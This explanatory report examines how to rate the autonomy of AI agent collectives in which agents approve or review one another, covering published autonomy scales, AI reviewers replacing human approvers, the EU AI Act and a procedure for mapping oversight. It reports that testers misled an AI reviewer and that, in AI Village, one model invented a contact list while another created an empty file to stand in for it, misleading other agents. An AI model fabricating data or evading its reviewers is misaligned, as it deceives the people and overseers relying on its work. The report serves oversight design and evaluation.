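# How to rate the autonomy of AI agent collectives whose members oversee one another

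## What autonomy levels measure, and what changes when agents oversee one another

An autonomy level measures how far an AI system acts without direction, approval or intervention from whoever oversees it. Researchers have proposed several scales of these levels, and before deploying a system, companies use them to decide how much supervision it needs. The scales mostly describe a single system with a person in charge. Some AI products now consist of several agents that divide a task among themselves and check each other's work. This report calls a set of AI agents a collective if they work on shared tasks and pass work, instructions or approvals to one another. It is not obvious how to grade a collective, even one with only two agents.

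Suppose one agent writes code and a second agent approves or refuses every command the first tries to run. A person sets the task and sees only the finished work. One could call the coding agent tightly supervised, because it needs permission for every command, but one could just as well call the pair almost fully autonomous, because no person grants that permission.

Products in everyday use come close to this. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a second agent reviews actions in place of the user. Codex works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer where it may read files, edit some of them and run local commands. To do anything outside the sandbox, it must ask the second agent, which approves or denies the request and gives its reasons. After a denial, Codex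 looks for a safer route or stops and asks the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" in its documentation, because the limits on what Codex may touch don't change. Anthropic announced a similar change to its coding agent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). From August 14, new sessions on several subscription plans send actions to an automated check instead of to the user. One team at Adobe runs Claude Code this way to build and verify web pages, and its engineers receive finished code changes to review.

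### Agent, autonomy, capability, oversight

"AI agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s, and *Agentic AI* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, cites an OECD report that lists around ten competing definitions. A plain definition is enough for rating purposes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and that operates and takes actions in an environment. The coding agent fits this definition, and so does the pair as a whole, since the definition allows for more than one model. This suggests that a rating will depend on what the rater counts as part of the system.

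Definitions of autonomy agree that an agent has less of it when someone else is more involved. In the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent with high autonomy decides and acts on its own, while one with low autonomy stops for approval at frequent checkpoints. The definitions differ on what autonomy is a property of. Feng and colleagues treat it as a property of the design, meaning how far the developer built the agent to work without its user. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat it as the agent's capacity to act without external direction or control. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats it as a property of the deployment, produced jointly by the model's behavior, the user's way of supervising and the product's design, so the same model can be more autonomous in one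 deployment than in another. The deployment view seems the most useful for rating a system that is already running, because a rater can observe what people and agents do but can only infer what a designer intended.

Capability is how well an agent performs its tasks, usually as measured by benchmarks. A very capable agent can still have low autonomy, just as an engineer may know exactly how to carry out a repair and still need a manager's signature first. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use this comparison to justify two separate scales at ExxonMobil, one for what an agent can do and one for what the company allows it to do. In their account, capability only sets a ceiling on permitted autonomy. They apply the scheme to a data engineering agent already in use at the company, which has a high capability level but which the company deliberately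 holds to a lower level of autonomy. Conversely, Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that can do almost nothing because its only tool is a calculator, but that has high autonomy because it runs all day in the background with nobody looking at it.

Autonomy is also distinct from agency, the word Feng and colleagues use for an agent's capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows with the tools the agent has. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that whether a person must approve an action depends on how the designers set the agent's autonomy, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself. An agent that needs approval can still take an irreversible action, so its autonomy level is a poor measure of danger, and a rater who wants to know how much harm a system could do has to assess that separately.

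Data from real use provide some evidence that autonomy and capability can change separately. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, whereas better models alone would be expected to cause jumps at each release. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time, even though both groups had the same product. Anthropic notes that the length of a stretch is an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since a faster model finishes sooner and the mix of users was changing. Autonomy and capability are still related. Within Anthropic, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and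 December 2025 while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, which suggests that people gave the tool more freedom as it began to work better.

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a tester first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks and then adds more and more help from a user until the agent reaches a chosen pass mark. The kind of help it needed determines its level, and an agent that passes alone counts as fully autonomous. Because the test measures how much help an agent needs, it comes close to measuring capability instead of autonomy. The coding agent in the pair might need no help and still have to ask before every command. The test could help a developer choose a level for a new agent, but it would misgrade an agent that is already working under restrictions.

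Oversight is the power to instruct, approve, block, correct or stop an agent. Any human or AI with that power is an overseer, regardless of how well they use it. In the pair, the approving agent is an overseer of the coding agent.

### Five levels by the user's role

Most later scales are modeled on the one in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International. It grades vehicles from Level 0, where a human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the vehicle needs no driver under any conditions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea further back, to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment.

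Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role the user plays, and hold everything else constant. At each level, the same agent, with the same tools, gets the same request to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out.

At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the work, and the agent helps on demand. For example, the agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, and summarizes a report when asked. It may propose an action, but it acts only after the user agrees.

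At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent both plan and do the work, and the user can edit anything the agent has done or take over at any time. In the example, the user gives the reading to the agent and keeps the data analysis.

At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent now leads, and the user supplies expertise and preferences. The user may have no way to take control directly, but can ask for changes. For example, if the user asks to see the research questions before the agent starts any statistical analysis, the agent revises its plan.

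At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent involves them only when it can't get past an obstacle or needs approval for an action. For example, it might ask for a database password, or ask the user to approve a report format it has already chosen. A level 3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report before choosing a format.

At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent turns the request into a finished report by itself. The user can read the activity logs but can influence the work only by pressing an emergency off switch.

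An "approver" has less control than the word suggests. The role belongs to the second-highest level, because a level 4 agent makes its own plans and asks only about exceptions. An agent that has to consult its user before every action has low autonomy in Feng and colleagues' terms, however capable it is. The level depends on how much the overseer decides, and the existence of an approval step is weak evidence of that.

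Other researchers have quickly adopted the scale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalog of deployed agents, bases its autonomy requirement for inclusion on level 2. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses the levels to describe an agent's freedom in relation to its human user, as part of a wider risk assessment.

### Six grades by what the system does alone

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving levels more directly. Their grades run from A.0 to A.5 and refer to a principal, meaning whoever directs or controls the system.

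| Grade | What the system does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, no autonomy | Acts only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1, restricted | Carries out a single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2, partial | Carries out a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3, intermediate | Performs most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
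| A.4, high | Performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight for when those circumstances do not hold |
| A.5, full | Performs all tasks | Has no oversight or control |

Their account rates systems on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), goal complexity and generality. Their examples show why they use all four. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both rated A.3 for autonomy, but Claude scores higher on the other three dimensions. Claude operates other software and works across many kinds of task, while AlphaGo can affect nothing outside a board game. A Waymo self-driving car is rated A.4 and has a correspondingly high efficacy score because it moves through real traffic.

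Lassiter and Bent distinguish autonomy scales that center on the agent's task performance, such as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, from those that center on the user's role, such as Feng and colleagues'. They also cite Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades as an example of autonomy evaluation that relies on capability benchmarks. This is somewhat overstated, since the grades mention no benchmark and each one also describes the principal. But the grades are ambiguous because they describe what a system "can" do independently. An agent that could do everything alone, but whose company requires it to ask first, could be given two different grades. When rating a working system, it seems safer to read the principal's column first.

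### One system, one overseer

Both scales have only one overseer role. Feng and colleagues assign it to the user, defined as whoever issues the initial request. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign it to the principal, in most cases one person or one set of people. Both papers allow for another AI system in that role, but neither has a second role for anyone else who might also be overseeing the agent.

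This produces several ratings for a chain of agents. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot consults an agent with specialist medical knowledge. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. One can therefore rate the chatbot relative to the person and the medical agent relative to the chatbot, but the scale has no rule for combining the two ratings into one for the whole arrangement. Feng and colleagues also discuss multi-agent systems in connection with autonomy certificates, their proposed documents stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. There they consider the mix of members' levels but don't assign a level to the system itself. They note that a system made up only of level 1 agents would stall because every agent would be waiting for instructions, and that a system made up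 only of level 5 agents might be hard to steer or audit.

The opening pair fits the scales even less well than the chain does, because the approving agent never asked for the code. It is an overseer but not a user in Feng and colleagues' sense. If a rater still grades the coding agent with the approving agent as its overseer, the coding agent gets a low level because it needs approval for every command. If only the riskier commands went to the approving agent, as in Codex, level 4 would fit better. If the rater instead grades the pair with the person as overseer, the pair gets level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale and A.5 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, because the person had no part in anything between the request and the result. The pair would drop to level 4 if the approving agent could pass hard cases to the person (escalation).

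A member rating is the autonomy level of one agent relative to its immediate overseer, which may be a person or another agent. A collective rating is the autonomy level of the whole group relative to humans. The two ratings are the same when a system has only one agent and one human overseer, which is presumably why the published scales don't distinguish them.

The reviewer swap in Codex affects the member and collective ratings differently. Before the swap, a person answered each request to leave the sandbox, and now an agent does. The coding agent has the same model, tools and limits, and must ask permission at the same points, so its member rating need not change. That rating can stay the same when the human leaves the approval chain, so it cannot be a measure of human control. The collective rating changes a good deal, because the person now hears only about the cases in which the coding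 agent gives up and asks.

The gap widens as a collective grows. If it adds one agent to test the code and another to review the design, every line of code passes more inspections, but the person still makes the same few decisions or none. Someone who read only the member ratings would think the system was more closely supervised.

The collective rating shows how much humans decide, but it isn't enough on its own because it leaves out the effect of one agent reviewing another. A coding agent with no reviewer, working for a person who sees only the finished product, would get the same collective rating as the pair. Yet the approving agent may well prevent harm. Trębacz and colleagues give a reason to expect some benefit from a separate reviewer: the main agent is trained to complete the task, so it is under pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to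 decide whether the action should go ahead. They also warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security, and that their testers found ways to mislead it. Internal oversight, in which one AI member of a collective oversees another, can thus make a system safer without giving any human more control over it. A reader of the rating therefore needs to know about both internal oversight and human control.

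The choice of rating matters because organizations attach safeguards to levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for a system at A.1, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a means of override. A company that applied the coding agent's member rating to the pair would choose the lighter safeguards for a system in which no person approves anything. Zheng and colleagues come nearest to avoiding this error. They apply their levels of permitted autonomy to whole applications, including those made of several interacting agents, and define each level by what the humans do. They also note that the behavior of such an application may not come from any single component. A rating should therefore cover the whole collective and be based on what its humans do, but a rater still needs a way to establish what the humans in a particular collective really decide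 and how effective the agents' reviews of one another are.

As of December 2026, no published standard appears to cover rating the autonomy of collectives whose agents oversee one another, so a rater has to assemble a procedure from parts that researchers developed for other purposes. The rater first decides whose oversight counts toward the rating. The rater then draws a boundary around the collective, maps who can instruct, approve, block, correct or stop whom, counts the decisions that humans still make, and checks that the recorded approvals were considered rather than reflexive. Next, the rater tests whether the agents' reviews restrain anything. The procedure needs some adjustments for teams with human members. The rater can assign a level and state what it covers only after these steps.

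## Deciding whether oversight by another AI counts

The coding agent and its reviewer could be rated at either end of an autonomy scale, depending on whether the reviewer's approval counts as oversight, so a rater has to decide this first. On the any-overseer view, an agent has less autonomy whenever a person or another AI can direct or block it. On the humans-only view, only people count as overseers. On the extension view, an AI reviewer's work counts as human oversight if people wrote its policy and it sends them the cases it can't settle.

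### Any overseer

Feng and colleagues explicitly count oversight by either a human or an AI. They say the user may be "human or AI" and observe that users in multi-agent systems are commonly other agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also allow for control by another AI system "or control mechanism".

This view suits a developer who is choosing parts for a larger system. An agent that stops every few minutes to ask a question will delay a program just as it would delay a person, and the developer needs to know that in advance. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates for multi-agent systems with this use in mind. They warn that a group of only level 1 agents would stall, and that a group of only level 5 agents might communicate too rarely for people to steer it. They expect better results from a mixture of levels, or from many level 2 agents working together.

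This seems sensible as engineering advice, but it is a poor guide to human control. In a group of level 2 agents, each agent can edit its partner's work and take it over at any time, but none of the partners has to be a person. The level 1 group needs someone to hand out tasks, but a level 5 agent could do that. If one level 5 agent directed 99 level 1 agents, the average level would be 1.04, even though no human would decide anything after the initial request.

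A rater might try to avoid this by using the highest member rating instead of the average, which would give that group a 5. This works when oversight forms a chain, because no other agent oversees the last agent in the chain. In the coding pair, that agent is the reviewer. Nobody approves its decisions, so its own level is 5.

Treating an overseeing agent as the user fails when agents oversee one another. Suppose that agents A and B each write half of a program, and each needs the other's approval for any consequential change. If we treat each as the other's user, both are at level 4, so the average and highest ratings are also 4. Now suppose that A and B stop reviewing each other and ask a person for the same approvals. Both are still at level 4, so any formula that uses only member ratings gives the same result as before, even though a person now approves every consequential change and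 previously approved none.

The same thing can happen in a group of any size. If every member has an overseer inside the group, the chain of overseers must eventually return to an agent already in the chain, because the group is finite. Every member can then be at level 4 or below even though humans make no decisions.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "control mechanism" would broaden the view further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring and intervention tools, such as filters on a model's output, as nearly ubiquitous among the most advanced AI systems. If a filter counts as an overseer, almost every such system has one, and a rater learns very little from its presence.

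### One agent or two

There is a more basic objection to the any-overseer view, which is that a developer can change the rating by relabelling the software. The argument goes like this:

1. A single agent writes a command, checks it against a list of safety criteria, and then runs it or discards it. A person sets the task and sees the finished work.
2. No person approves anything in between, so the agent is at level 5 relative to humans. The fact that it checks its own work doesn't change this.
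3. The developer splits the software into a writing agent, which proposes commands, and a checking agent, which applies the criteria. Both use the same model and the same information, and together they run and discard exactly the same commands as the single agent did.
4. The person still sets the same task, sees the same result and has the same opportunities to step in.
5. A measure of independence from humans can depend only on what humans do or could do. None of that has changed, so the rating should still be level 5.

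On the any-overseer view, however, the writing agent's rating falls at step 3 because the agent now needs permission. The developer could raise the rating again by merging the two agents, and Feng and colleagues' definition of an agent fits the software whether the two are merged or separate.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, give some independent support for treating the pair as one unit. They ask when a population of agents amounts to a society, and they exclude a coding system made up of a planner, an executor and a reviewer. The three agents have different functions but no objectives of their own, so the smallest unit that acts independently is the whole system. By contrast, an agent that trades for profit in a market can pursue its objective against the wishes of the market's operator. Their test concerns objectives, not oversight, so it can't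 show that the reviewer's approval is worthless, but it does suggest that the three agents should be rated as a group.

The natural reply is that most reviewers are more useful than the one in step 3. A separate checker may have information that the writer lacks, such as a list of files the company wants to protect. It may also judge a command without reading the writer's reasons for thinking it harmless, which makes it less likely to repeat the writer's mistake. Most importantly, the system can enforce the checker's veto. An agent that checks its own work can skip the check or find a reason to ignore the result, but it can't do either if its commands run only after a separate program releases them.

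Developers already value this kind of separation. In their companion report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio and colleagues advise building shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. They cite a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running critical safeguards where the agent can't tamper with them. That advice is about people's power to stop an agent, but an AI reviewer's veto needs the same protection to restrain an agent. Bengio and colleagues also discuss using an AI system that isn't an agent as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action breaks a safety specification and block the action if that probability was too high.

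As the reply claims, a separate checker can restrain the writer, although how much it does so in practice needs testing. But this doesn't refute step 5. The checker is software, so when it blocks a command, the person has done no more than before. The writing agent does depend on the checking agent, but that is compatible with the relabelling argument's conclusion that the two together are no more dependent on a person.

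### Autonomous from whom, and in what

An agent is autonomous only in relation to something else. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, distinguished between autonomy from the environment, whose stimuli might otherwise dictate an agent's behavior, and autonomy from other agents. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, added that an agent is autonomous or dependent with respect to a particular goal and a particular resource that it needs. The question "How autonomous is this agent?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the agent is autonomous from, and for which goal and resource.

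A complete autonomy rating specifies the agent, the party it is autonomous from, and the matter in question. In the coding pair, the coding agent depends on the reviewer for permission to run commands. The pair doesn't depend on any person for that permission, though it depends on a person for its task and perhaps for a password. The descriptions "the coding agent is closely supervised" and "the pair is almost fully autonomous" may both be correct, because they describe different relations.

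Castelfranchi and Falcone also point out that acting within a group limits an agent's autonomy but can give it powers and resources, and can even increase its autonomy. Codex, which came long after their work, is a good example. Its coding agent can't leave the sandbox without the reviewer's permission. But it can get that permission while the user is asleep, so it gets further without a person than it did when it had to wait for the user to wake up.

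Castelfranchi also distinguished executive from motivational autonomy. Roughly, executive autonomy is freedom to choose how to pursue a goal, and motivational autonomy is freedom to choose which goals to pursue. Feng and colleagues' levels mostly grade executive autonomy, since even their level 5 agent works on something the user requested. A collective whose agents invented new projects for one another would be independent in a way that level 5 doesn't capture, and a rater should record that separately.

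The relation a rater should report depends on what the rating is for. An engineer assembling a system wants to know how an agent behaves toward whatever calls it. A manager or regulator deciding how much supervision people should provide wants to know how much people already provide, so the humans-only view looks better for them.

### Only humans

The European Union's AI Act treats autonomy as independence from people. Article 3 defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, explains this as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and an ability to operate without human intervention. An AI reviewer isn't human, so on the plainest reading its intervention doesn't make a system less autonomous.

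*Article 14* is more specific. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons", the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies, can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
- stay alert to the tendency to rely on its output too much
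- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. An organization may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for some policing, migration, border control and asylum uses. A second AI model couldn't replace one of those people, however accurate it was.

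*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left this wording in Article 14 unchanged. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article's obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I.

The Act is less useful for grading autonomy. Article 14 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with a system's level of autonomy, but the Act has no scale of levels. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), any reasonable degree of independence meets the autonomy part of the definition, so an agent that asks about everything and one that asks about nothing could both qualify.

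Article 14 also concerns what people can do, whereas an autonomy level describes how much they actually decide. Someone who watches a level 5 agent's logs and can switch it off has some of the powers Article 14 lists, but may never use them. A high autonomy rating therefore doesn't prove that a company has broken the law.

The humans-only view is also less clear-cut than it appears, because people nearly always control software through other software. The European Commission acknowledges in its non-binding guidelines that human involvement can be direct, through manual controls, or indirect, through automated controls that let people delegate or supervise. One could argue that an AI reviewer applying a company's policy is such an automated control, so its approvals are a form of human involvement.

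### AI review as an extension of human oversight

Bengio and colleagues lend some support to that argument. They note that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. In their account, human oversight requires "structured human decisions at defined intervention points", and the organization deploying the agents should match its interventions to how risky and reversible each action is. They list four forms of human oversight: approval before an action, monitoring during the work, review of actions in batches, and AI-assisted oversight. People can relax the approval requirements as agents prove reliable.

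A large company could more realistically supervise agents through an AI reviewer than by having employees read every command. A person who writes the reviewer's policy, samples its decisions and answers its questions has real influence over the work. A rater would be wrong to ignore that influence just because an AI is involved.

"AI-assisted" oversight can mean two different things. Suppose a collective proposes 1,000 actions in a day. An AI reviewer might pick out the 20 strangest and show them to a person, who decides what to do about them. Or it might approve or refuse all 1,000 itself, deciding in the person's place. Only the first arrangement fits Bengio and colleagues' own requirement that humans make the decisions.

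Escalation doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a company tells its AI reviewer to escalate to a person any command that might affect customer data. In the first month the reviewer decides 990 commands itself and escalates ten. On the extension view, human oversight covers all 1,000, although a person decided only ten. In the second month the reviewer escalates nothing, perhaps because no command affected customer data, or perhaps because it failed to recognize those that did. The arrangement meets the conditions of the extension view as well as it did before, because people wrote the policy and are still available to answer. They would discover a missed case only by checking the reviewer's approvals.

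According to Bengio and colleagues, a core research gap in delegating oversight to AI is that nobody has verified the overseeing AIs' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intended. They also warn that delegation could erode a developer's understanding of its own risk management. Leading developers already use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the result. It would therefore be risky to assume that an AI reviewer will reliably follow a policy written by people.

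Having a responsible operator doesn't settle whether oversight by another AI counts, either. Where agents delegate to other agents, Bengio and colleagues want whoever operates the coordinating software to maintain coherent oversight across the chain. This is a sensible way to assign a duty, but a company can be responsible for every command its agents run even if no employee has decided on any of them.

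The extension view is right that an AI reviewer can lead to human decisions. If the reviewer passes a case to a person to decide, that person's choice counts. It also counts if a person reads a batch of the reviewer's approvals and reverses one in time to matter. Approvals that the reviewer gives by itself don't count.

### Rules written in advance

People chose the reviewer's policy and the limits of the sandbox in which the coding agent works. At level 4, as Feng and colleagues describe it, the user can specify before the work begins which actions will need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. Such rules should not count as new human decisions each time the software applies them, because otherwise a collective could run unattended for a year and accumulate millions of human decisions.

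The case for counting them is strongest when rules leave the software no discretion. If a person forbids the deletion of certain files and the operating system enforces the ban, it seems fair to say that the person has decided the outcome of every later attempt to delete them. Lee and colleagues argue similarly that, because trading algorithms rigidly execute strategies that people have programmed, any patterns that emerge from their trading are consequences of human design choices. Recital 12 of the AI Act also excludes systems that merely execute rules defined by people from its definition of AI, although its criterion is whether a system can infer, not whether it is autonomous.

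However, the person who wrote the rule never saw the case. Suppose one of the protected files becomes corrupted and starts to damage a database, and deleting it would stop the damage. The system will keep the file. The person who banned deletion might well have made an exception, but had no chance to. In rating autonomy, a human decision is a point at which a person could have changed or stopped an action and made the choice, and there was no such point here. The European Commission treats delegation similarly. In one of its examples, people delegate a process to an expert system, which takes their input and produces a recommendation on its own, and the system still has some independence of action.

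Most policies for AI reviewers aren't fixed rules. An instruction to refuse risky commands leaves the reviewer to work out what is risky, and Feng and colleagues note that agents may struggle to determine reliably which actions are consequential. Two reviewers could follow the same instruction and disagree about the same command, in which case the person who wrote the instruction can hardly have decided whether the command should run.

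A rule counts as one human decision, made when a person writes it, however many times the software applies it. Someone who watches the agents work and tightens a rule in response has made a decision at run time. The description of the collective should include its fixed limits because they narrow what it can do, and one well-chosen limit may prevent more harm than 500 hurried approvals.

### Two ratings side by side

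In the rest of the procedure, the rater reports each agent's member rating alongside the collective rating, which is relative only to humans. An AI reviewer can affect the collective rating only by bringing a decision to a person who then makes it. The variations on the coding pair have the following ratings on Feng and colleagues' scale.

| Arrangement | Coding agent's member rating | Collective rating |
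|---|---|---|
| One agent checks its own commands | 5 | 5 |
| A second agent must approve every command | Low | 5 |
| A second agent must approve risky commands | 4 | 5 |
| A second agent must approve risky commands and passes hard cases to a person | 4 | 4 |
| A person must approve risky commands | 4 | 4 |
| A person must approve every command | Low | Low |

Splitting one agent into two changes the member rating but not the collective rating, as the relabelling argument requires. The table also shows a weakness of the levels, since the ratings are the same whether a person approves every risky command or only the hard cases. The first could mean a thousand decisions and the second ten, so a rater has to count the decisions to see the difference.

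Reporting two kinds of rating has drawbacks. A collective of 30 agents has at least 30 member ratings, and more if some agents have several overseers. A buyer who wants a single number may choose the most reassuring one, which will often be a member rating. Raters also need further rules for applying the phrase "relative to humans" when people work inside the collective.

The collective rating gives human decisions a special status even when they are bad. Feng and colleagues accept that a user's intervention can make the result worse, for instance when the information is too complex for the user to follow. A lower collective rating means that people decide more, which doesn't necessarily make the results better.

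Bad incentives may be the most serious drawback. A developer who adds an excellent AI reviewer gets no credit for it in the collective's rating. The developer could lower that rating more cheaply by hiring someone to click "approve" on every risky command, unless the rater checks whether that person is deciding anything.

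## Setting the boundary of the collective and mapping who oversees whom

A rater first has to decide which agents belong to the collective. This was easy for the coding pair, but a company may run dozens of agents, some of which share tasks, files or passwords with agents elsewhere. An invented example with five agents illustrates the choices.

A software company runs five AI agents: a planner, three coders and a reviewer. An engineer gives the planner a goal for the week, and the planner divides it into tasks for the coders. When a coder finishes a change, it files a merge request to add the change to the company's shared code, and the reviewer checks the request. The planner also proposes releases, which send the current shared code to customers. In a typical week the agents take 20,000 actions, including 400 merge requests and 10 releases.

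The company could arrange approvals in two ways. In arrangement A, the reviewer can send a change back to its coder, but the engineer approves every merge and release. In arrangement B, the reviewer approves merges, and the engineer approves releases and answers six escalations a week. In both arrangements, the engineer can undo a merge and switch off all five agents at any time.

Organizations do move from one arrangement to the other. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* describes a public-sector body whose agents sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. In one design, an expert confirmed every item before the agents sent it. As the sorting became more accurate, the designers dropped that step, and in the working system an expert sees only the items that the software sorts with low confidence.

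### Which agents belong

The most natural boundary is a shared task, so that the collective contains every agent working toward the same result (all five in the example). But the boundary then depends on how broadly the rater describes the task. Each coder also has its own task, so a narrow description would split the group into several collectives of one. It seems best to describe the task as the goal a person set, because the collective rating concerns how much people decide on the way from that goal to the result.

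The boundary could also depend on who operates the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sorts systems by who governs them: one organization, several organizations under agreed rules, or nobody in particular. This helps identify who could fix a problem, but it can make the collective too large or too small. The company's help-desk agent has the same operator as the coders but may have nothing to do with them, while a customer's agent that reports bugs may influence the coders every day, although the company doesn't run it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that companies can overlook such agents, because a system built for human customers gains an agent the company doesn't control whenever a customer sends one to use it. Buying an agent from a vendor doesn't add an uncontrolled agent, because the vendor and the company deploy it jointly.

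Shared permissions matter because an agent can sometimes use another agent's permissions. In what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, an agent that lacks permission for an action asks one that has it, and the second agent assumes the request is legitimate. If a coder can't change the customer database but can get a database agent to do so, a map that omits the database agent will understate what the coder can do. But unrelated agents may share a password only because somebody set up their accounts carelessly, so a shared password alone doesn't show that they belong to the same collective.

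The broadest boundary includes every agent that affects another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* defines a multi-agent system roughly this way. Agents can affect each other through shared files as well as messages. In AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When a Claude model was asked to look up the list, it created an empty file with a suitable name. Agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for the list. Someone who looked only at the messages between those agents would have missed part of the cause. But if every effect counted, a collective with internet access would have almost no boundary.

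As a workable compromise, the rater can start with the agents that share a human-set task, then add any AI under the same operator that can instruct, approve, block, correct or stop one of them, and any agent whose permissions a member can borrow. The rater leaves out agents that only influence the members, such as the customer's bug reporter, and lists them separately. This takes some judgment, so the rater should publish the list of members with the rating. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) similarly requires performance tests to specify which tools and external services belong to the system under test.

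The people outside the boundary also need to be sorted into those who oversee the collective and those it only affects. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) analyzes the user or institution that delegates authority as part of the system, along with the model, the surrounding software and the environment. It treats the people whom the system affects separately, since they may suffer the consequences without having any control. In the example, the engineer is an overseer, but a customer who loses data because of a faulty release is not, even if they complain afterwards.

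### Moving the reviewer across the boundary

Suppose the company uses arrangement B but describes its collective as the planner and the three coders, leaving out the reviewer. It could then truthfully state that every merge needs approval from outside the collective. If it included the reviewer, the same approvals would be internal oversight, even though the software and the engineer's weekly work would be unchanged.

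The collective rating is the same in both cases, but the company's statement is misleading because a buyer could easily assume that "outside approval" means approval by a person. An AI reviewer under the same operator therefore belongs inside the collective.

Some AI reviewers are outside the collective. If a bank buys the software and uses its own agent to accept or reject each release, the software company can't rewrite that agent's instructions or switch it off. The bank's agent may be a better check for that reason, and the rater should record it as outside oversight by an AI. The rater also has to find out whether the agent passes any releases to a person, because people at the bank may not look at any of them.

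### Classifiers and fixed rules

Many approvals come from something simpler than a reviewer agent. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model decides whether to let an action through. Anthropic explains that most actions never reach the classifier because a fixed list allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. Users can add rules that always allow certain commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, rules that forbid an action or require the user's consent also take effect before the classifier.

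*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* counts a system as an agent only if it plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats the cycle. A fixed rule or a classifier that only answers yes or no doesn't meet this definition, so it doesn't need a member rating. It still belongs on the oversight map because it can approve or block actions.

The rater should treat a classifier's approvals as internal oversight, like the reviewer's, because the classifier judges each case. The rater should map a fixed rule separately and name the person who wrote it. The rule counts as one human decision, though a rule that requires the user's consent also sends later decisions to a person.

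Users can write their own rules, so two people with the same product may have quite different maps of who oversees whom. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands, and many of these rules permitted practically any command. Auto mode drops allow rules known to be this broad. A rater therefore has to map the system as a particular company has set it up, rather than rely on a map of the product.

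### Drawing the oversight map

The map shows who can instruct, approve, block, correct or stop whom. The rater draws it in five steps:

1. List the nodes: every agent, classifier, fixed rule and person, and every kind of consequential action, such as a merge or a release.
2. Draw a separate arrow for each power that one node has over another.
3. Mark the arrows that start from a human.
4. Trace each consequential action back to the nearest human who could have stopped it.
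5. Mark any loops in which agents approve one another.

Instructing an agent means setting or changing its task. An action that needs approval can't go ahead until the approver agrees, whereas the power to block only lets someone prevent an action that would otherwise go ahead. Correcting means having work changed or undone, and stopping means halting the agent itself. These powers need separate arrows because a person may have one without the others. For instance, someone may be able to refuse an agent's next request but not interrupt what it is already doing. For this reason, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving human reviewers authority to stop agents and roll back their actions.

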